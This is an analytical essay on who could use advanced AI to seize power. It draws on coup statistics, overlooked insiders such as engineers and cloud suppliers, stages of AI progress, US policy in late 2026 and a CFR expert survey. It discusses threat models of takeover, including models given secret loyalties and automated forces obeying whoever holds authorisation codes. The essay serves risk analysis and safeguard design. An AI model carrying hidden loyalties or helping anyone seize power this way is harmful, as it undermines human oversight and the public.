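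Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup agency and prospects for democracy*, sort coups by whether their leaders belonged to the political elite, whatever their rank. They count Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as an outsider coup, although a general took part, and his 1954 coup as an insider coup, because Nasser, still a colonel, was by then a member of the junta. Outsiders led 286 of the 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017 and succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 76.4% for insiders. Outsiders therefore led about 83 coups that succeeded, or 36% of all successful coups, and insiders led about 146.

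A ranking can be right about every individual and still miss much of the danger. Suppose an army has ten officers in the political elite and 1,000 outside it, and its successful coups follow the worldwide pattern. Each of the ten is then about 176 times as likely to take power as each of the others. A list of the ten most dangerous officers would correctly name those ten, but the other 1,000 would still carry out more than a third of successful coups.

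Another reason insiders may still deserve more attention is that their coups seem a little more likely than outsiders' to end in lasting dictatorship. Albrecht and colleagues found that an autocracy was about twice as likely to become a democracy within roughly two years of a coup attempt by outsiders, while attempts by insiders had no clear effect. Attempts by outsiders made it about seven times as likely that a different autocracy would replace the old one, and attempts by insiders made it more than ten times as likely. Gaddafi is an obvious exception, since he was an outsider whose coup led to a lasting dictatorship.

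### How often do coups come as a surprise?

The July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey surprised most observers. International Crisis Group's *How Do You Forecast a Coup?* cites a statistical estimate that put the chance at only 2.5%. John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, said that it "surprised everybody, including the people in Turkey", according to Bangkok Post's *Turkey unlikely victim of unlikely coup*.

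Gabon's coup attempt in January 2019 was even less expected. The Conversation's *The coup in Gabon surprised everyone* reports that forecasters had ranked only two sub-Saharan countries, Tanzania and Seychelles, as safer from coups, and that Gabon had gone more than 50 years without an attempt. Kelly Ondo Obiang, a little-known lieutenant, led the attempt while President Ali Bongo was ill. The plotters admitted in their appeal that they had limited support, and the attempt quickly collapsed.

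The forecasts in these cases may still have been good. If forty countries each have a 2.5% chance of a coup attempt in a given year, one attempt among them is normal. Forecasters can estimate where a coup is likely more easily than when, as Good Authority explains, but neither estimate identifies the plotter. The political scientist Edward Luttwak thought this was a basic problem, complaining that science can hardly account for the "political ambitions of a few strategically well placed individuals" (quoted in Anderson, 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*).

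It is hard to say how often coups surprise governments or intelligence services, because the main datasets record who acted and whether they won, but not whether anyone expected the attempt. The recorded attempts are also a biased sample. Security services can arrest plotters they discover early, so the plots that become attempts are disproportionately the ones they missed. Plots that never became attempts are harder to find. The encyclopedia article *Coup d'état* describes a 2023 study which found that international news is sufficient for recording coups, but that researchers need local sources for plots and rumours.

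Local sources can also reveal discontent among people left out of rankings. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, in the capital. The government said it had regained control within hours. The Conversation's *Niger's failed coup is a warning to the Sahel's military rulers* (2026) reports that junior officers and frontline soldiers were allegedly involved. The year before, soldiers at one garrison had mutinied over poor supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. An observer could have noticed this motive without knowing which soldiers would act.

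### Less visible kinds of actor

The table lists five kinds of actor who could matter in an AI-enabled takeover but rarely appear in rankings.

| Actor | What they could use | Why rankings miss them | What usually limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputies and security chiefs | Forces and systems they run for a leader | They act in the leader's name | Rival units and the leader's suspicion |
| Senior engineers | Access to AI systems on which others rely | Few outsiders know their names | Colleagues who check their work |
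| Foreign intelligence services inside a company | The company's models and their own state's resources | They work in secret | The company's security and the host country's counter-intelligence |
| Suppliers and cloud operators | Chips, data centres and software updates | They look like neutral utilities | Contracts, regulators and customers who can leave |
| Little-known firms | A component that many armies or ministries use | They are small and have no famous leader | Customers' own tests |

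Among the actors these rankings overlook, security chiefs have the strongest historical record of seizing power. In 2023, two of them overthrew presidents whom their soldiers were supposed to protect from a coup. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July. Africa Confidential reported speculation that Bazoum had been about to retire him, and said that loyal troops at first appeared prepared to resist. A month later General Brice Oligui Nguema, the head of Gabon's Republican Guard, overthrew President Ali Bongo, whom a lieutenant had failed to remove four years earlier.

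A ranking that lists only generals can also miss police and judges. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts the 2010 police uprising in Ecuador, which the army helped to defeat, as a coup attempt. It expects "new coups", led by courts, protest movements and other civilian forces, to become the most likely kind of coup in many countries that mix democracy with autocracy.

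Coup data contain almost no evidence about the other four kinds of actor in the table. Singh counts only attempts that involve part of the state's own military, police or security forces, and he excludes attacks by mercenaries. Zemurray and Bonilla's invasion of Honduras wouldn't count, nor would a takeover by a software supplier.

In its discussion of secret loyalties, Forethought worries most about project leaders, but says that foreign adversaries or government officials might also introduce them. A ranking can miss the foreign danger even when it includes the country concerned, because an analyst who lists a government for what it does at home may not consider what its agents could do inside another country's AI company.

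### Many small risks

Suppose 200 little-known people each have a 0.05% chance of using AI to take power over some period. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Together, the 200 actors pose nearly twice the risk of one famous actor with a 5% chance, although the famous actor is a hundred times as dangerous as any one of them.

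A ranking usually lists several famous actors, so it is fairer to compare them as a group with the actors it leaves out. Five listed actors at 5% each total 25 percentage points, and the 200 unlisted actors total 10. The unlisted actors would then account for 29% of the combined 35 points.

These results depend on the chance assigned to each of the 200 people. If it is 0.01%, the total is only 2%, but if it is 0.1%, the total is 18%. An analyst has no way to tell these chances apart for people whose names they don't know.

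Shared conditions can raise or lower the chance that at least one of the 200 succeeds. Suppose they could succeed only if oversight of AI collapsed, which has a 10% chance, and that each would then have a 0.5% chance. Each person's overall chance is still 0.05%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, because successes would tend to happen together. If the collapse instead has a 1% chance and each person would then have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%, well below the one famous actor's chance.

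But an analyst may have estimated the 0.05% for normal times, without accounting for the collapse. If there is a 10% chance of a crisis that raises each person's chance from 0.05% to 1%, the total is about 17%. The analyst needs to check whether the small estimates already include bad years. Where the risks depend on one shared condition, preventing it protects against all 200 people without anyone having to find them.

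### Does obscurity mean weakness?

The best objection to worrying about hidden actors is that frontier computing is hard to hide. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and a lot of money, so a company's suppliers, neighbours and investors will know about it. Someone nobody has heard of probably has none of these resources. Each of the 200 people might then have a chance far below 0.05%, and the list of famous actors would be nearly complete.

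Coup history partly supports this view, since outsiders fail much more often than insiders. In a February 1936 revolt in Tokyo, lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers, who killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of the city centre. Orbach describes the young officers as timid, almost paralysed, in front of senior officers. The army turned against them once the emperor ordered it to put down the revolt.

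Stolen and open models weaken the objection. A thief who copies a frontier model doesn't have to build the data centre needed to train it. Anyone can download open-weight models, which on average have lagged the best closed ones by only a few months. Running many copies of either still takes a lot of hardware, so a stolen model is most useful to a state or a large company. A small group is more likely to be dangerous in tasks that need few copies, such as breaking into a computer system.

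Such rankings can overlook people with delegated authority. A deputy or an engineer doesn't need to own a data centre if their job gives them control of someone else's. Few people know what each part of a data centre is doing, even when its existence is widely known. If a company runs a million copies of its best system, a manager who can assign 1% of them controls 10,000, and may have to explain their use only to the chief executive.

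An automated army could have the same weakness. The young officers in Tokyo needed their seniors' approval, and their soldiers began to desert when it was clear that approval wouldn't come. Machines that check only whether an order carries the right authorisation would obey a lieutenant who held the codes as readily as a general, so rank would be a poor guide to who has the means.

### Leaving room for "other"

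Analysts can allow for missing actors by assigning a share of the risk to "other" before dividing the rest among the listed actors. The size of that share is a matter of judgement. Zero is hard to defend, but 36%, the proportion of successful coups that outsiders led, is probably too high for frontier AI, because lieutenants have had easier access to rifles than engineers outside the leading companies have to the best models.

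The share of risk assigned to "other" can change which safeguard looks best. Suppose the top three actors on a list account for 75% of the risk from everyone named. A safeguard aimed at those three would remove 90% of their risk, and a general safeguard would remove 60% of everyone's. If "other" has no share, the targeted safeguard removes 67.5% of the total, more than the general one. If "other" has 20%, the top three account for only 60% of the total, and the targeted safeguard removes 54%, less than the general one. The general safeguard is better whenever "other" has more than about 11%.

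Many of Forethought's recommendations don't require anyone to decide who the plotter is. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that AI companies audit models for secret loyalties, publish how they use their computing power, and build security that works even against their own senior executives. Security that can stop the chief executive should also stop an unknown engineer.

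They may also be easier to agree on. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections if they reason from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which position they will hold. A chief executive who would resent a rule aimed at chief executives has a more immediate reason to accept a general one, because it also protects the company from a disloyal deputy.

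Rankings also overlook the auditors and security staff who run the safeguards. Turkey's civilian leaders faced a similar problem after junior officers took power in 1960 and others tried to do the same in 1962 and 1963. Esen's *Civil Military Relations in Turkey* describes how prime ministers worked closely with the top generals to keep junior officers in check, and kept a general in the presidency in return for his loyalty to parliament. This had some success, and another junior officers' plot failed on 9 March 1971. But three days later the top generals forced the prime minister to resign, and in 1980 they took power themselves.

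## How does the order change as AI advances?

The earlier ranking covers the next few years. AI company leaders rank fourth because they have almost no armed force or legal authority, and military leaders rank fifth because soldiers in established democracies expect one another to refuse a coup. Further progress in AI could remove both obstacles.

### Four stages

The table divides that progress into four stages.

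| Stage | What is different | Factor that changes most | Who rises | Who falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | Several companies have similar models, and people do most of the research | Motive | Nobody by much | Nobody by much |
| Automated research | AI systems do most of the research, and one company may pull ahead | Means | The head of the leading company | Rival companies and the leader's own researchers |
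| Central project | A government controls the development of frontier AI | Opportunity | The head of state and the project's director | Heads of private AI companies |
| Automated state | Machines replace most soldiers and officials | Opportunity | Whoever commands the machines | Officers, officials and party elites who could have refused orders |

The stages may overlap or come in a different order. A government could take over AI development while people still do the research, and an autocracy could automate its police with models built abroad.

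In a close race, rivals soon match each new model, so nobody's means grow much compared with anyone else's. Their fear of one another can still grow, so motive changes most.

Automated research could change the order by putting one AI project clearly ahead. 80,000 Hours thinks the first project to automate its research might improve its AI so quickly that it gains a lasting advantage. Faster progress would also make a short lead matter more. If two companies are three months apart and both start to progress ten times as fast, the gap between their models grows to 30 months of progress at the old speed.

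A central project would take this advantage away from the company and put it under official secrecy. Any rival projects the government absorbed could no longer act as a check on the central project. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

Opportunity changes most, because an automated state has few people left who could refuse an order. Military leaders gain only if they control the machines and the head of state does not.

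### How P and R fare

The invented actors P and R illustrate when the order flips. P has large forces but little desire to rule, while R is ambitious but has few resources. In this example, R is a senior figure at an AI company that pulls ahead, and P holds high office in the state. The table starts from their original scores for means, motive and opportunity and keeps their motives fixed. The changes to means and opportunity are guesses.

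| Stage | P's scores | R's scores | Product (P, R) | Average (P, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.081, 0.126 | 0.63, 0.60 |
| Automated research | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.081, 0.360 | 0.63, 0.73 |
| Central project | 0.95, 0.1, 0.95 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.090, 0.054 | 0.67, 0.47 |
| Automated state | 1.0, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.100, 0.018 | 0.70, 0.40 |

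If the scores are multiplied, R leads in the close race and when research is automated, and P leads once the government takes over under the central project. If they are averaged, P also leads in the close race, but the later leaders are the same.

P's product can't rise above 0.1 while P's motive stays at 0.1. But a clear opening might tempt P and raise that motive, and a motive of 0.3 would give P a product of 0.3 in the automated state. By then P's product depends almost entirely on what the person in P's office wants.

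R falls in the ranking only if R loses control of the AI systems. If the government appoints R to run the central project, R might score 0.8 for means and 0.6 for opportunity, giving a product of 0.43, nearly five times P's. R might also use the automated research stage to make systems that the army later buys secretly loyal to R. With 0.9 for means and 0.6 for opportunity, R would score 0.49 in the automated state instead of 0.018. Auditors would have the best chance of preventing this while the company was still training those systems, long before they replaced any soldiers.

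### Where things stood in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The company has found no sustained doubling of its pace.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose that the 26% is a share of research time and that Claude did its part instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to take over at least half of the work.

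OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target is weak evidence of when such a system will exist.

Late 2026 is in the close-race stage, and automated research is under way at one or more companies. Open-weight models still lag the best closed ones by only months on average. The automated state is further off because armies still depend on soldiers.

### Is the US government taking control?

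By early December 2026 the US government was coordinating and warning AI companies but not running them. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other leaders are Emil Michael of the Department of War and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

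The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of hacks and other incidents. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

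The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating prosecutions and lawsuits that involve AI, and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

Some people have proposed public ownership. In July Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about such stakes. He pointed to the government's purchase of almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat.

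When an interviewer asked Michael about ownership in September, he said "I hope not," according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes much further than Altman's proposal, arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that the technology is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs.

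A 5% stake with no board seat would bring the government money but wouldn't let an official direct a model. The central project stage would begin when officials could decide how companies train their systems or who may use the computing power.

Congress could change the order in 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists proposals for independent evaluations, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human intelligence. None of these proposals would put the government in charge of building AI.

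A president who opposes such laws can veto them. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, but overriding a veto takes 67 and 290. They would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

### Software or factories?

Who gains from automated research also depends on what limits it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill distinguish three ways in which AI that improves AI could lead to very rapid progress:

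- A software explosion, in which AI systems write better algorithms and the number of chips need not grow.
- An AI-technology explosion, in which they also design better chips.
- A full-stack explosion, in which AI and robots also build more chips and the factories that make them.

They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default, because it could happen inside data centres that the leader already controls. A full-stack explosion would involve many countries and industries, because it would need mines, power stations and factories. The head of the leading company would therefore gain most from a software explosion, while large industrial states would gain more from a full-stack one.

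Software already contributed a lot to AI progress in early 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that computing power for training the largest models was growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Better algorithms and improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, each added a factor of about three, so software contributed a factor of about nine. If AI doubled the speed of software progress but not of hardware progress, overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast, measured in doublings per year.

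Whether software alone could cause an explosion depends partly on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Sceptics think this would eventually hold progress back however many AI researchers there were, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains. A standard formula from economics shows what is at stake. Let C be computing power and L research labour, both equal to 1 at the start:

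Research output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other. Suppose AI makes research labour 100 times as plentiful while computing power stays the same. If the two replace each other fairly easily (ρ = 0.5), output rises about 30-fold. If they don't (ρ = −1), output slightly less than doubles, and no amount of extra labour could double it. Progress also slows if ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

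A company can also discover how to build a stronger system before it has the machines to run it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the capability that software would allow from the capability that the available chips, electricity and cooling can support. If a new system needed 100 times the available computing power, and the supply doubled every year, its developer would wait more than six and a half years to run it. A tenfold gain in efficiency would halve the wait.

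Hardware limits would help large states, but probably none of them could expand alone. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), making chips can take more than 1,000 steps, and some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Japanese companies are important suppliers of silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings. A missing input can stop production far down the chain, so an ally that supplies one essential product would have some leverage over a much larger country.

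This leverage might not favour democracies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that authoritarian states would expand their industry faster and gain power at democracies' expense.

The type of explosion also determines how much time a government has to react. New factories and power stations take years to build and are easy to see, but a software explosion might be over before officials agreed on a response. If progress became ten times as fast, the Force's 120 days would contain more than three years of progress at the old speed. R might then seize power during automated research, and the central project that puts P ahead might never happen.

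### Why power might stay dispersed

80,000 Hours accepts that power could remain widely distributed. Automated research might speed up progress only a little, letting competitors catch up. Developers might also rely less on enormous training runs and more on giving models time to work through each problem. This would make it cheaper to enter the market, so more companies could reach the frontier. Competition would give the public access to strong models, and people who hold power now, including voters and the media, would resist anyone who tried to take it from them.

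Open models and theft also spread capability. Wiblin thinks China's government may be stealing the parameters of American models, which would give it fuller access to those models than the US government has.

The strongest evidence that AI capabilities will spread is how quickly rivals have caught up so far. But they did so while people were doing most of the research. Once progress speeds up, being the same number of months behind will mean a much larger gap in capability. Catching up might also require computing power that the leader has already bought.

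Spreading frontier AI across more companies and countries would reduce a company head's chances of concentrating power more than a head of state's. If 30 companies could build frontier AI, the head of any one of them would have little leverage. But a head of state could buy from any company willing to supply obedient machines, and would find one more easily among 30. Even with many frontier developers, there could therefore be many countries where one person controls an automated army.

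### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

Foreign policy experts disagree about whether frontier AI will spread. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed them between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that 46% expected frontier capabilities to be concentrated in 2035 and 54% expected them to spread.

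Respondents moved a slider from 0 to 100, with "two to three actors capable of building frontier AI systems" at one end and "dozens of actors with independent frontier AI development capacity" at the other. Any answer on the concentrated half counted as a forecast of concentration. Only 10% of respondents chose a point between 40 and 60, so most had a definite opinion.

Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, think the two groups disagree about how AI will develop. One expects bigger, more expensive models to keep getting better, so that only a few developers can afford to build them. The other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper.

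The sample is not representative of experts in general, and Brandt and Segal don't claim that it is. The Council emailed its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. About 84% of respondents were based in North America, and only 17% of those who gave their profession worked mainly in AI or computer science. Answers differed widely by age. Only 32% of the 95 respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Across the two younger groups, about 57% expected concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion came from the oldest respondents.

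The survey also asked what might change these forecasts. More than 60% of respondents said that the nationalisation of a frontier AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate capabilities. More than 65% said that a major open release of a frontier model, or a group of poorer countries pooling computing power, would spread them.

The slider question was about the number of developers, which only partly determines who holds power. Three quarters of respondents also thought actors outside government would gain leverage over states, and almost 70% thought frontier AI companies would gain the most political leverage of these actors.
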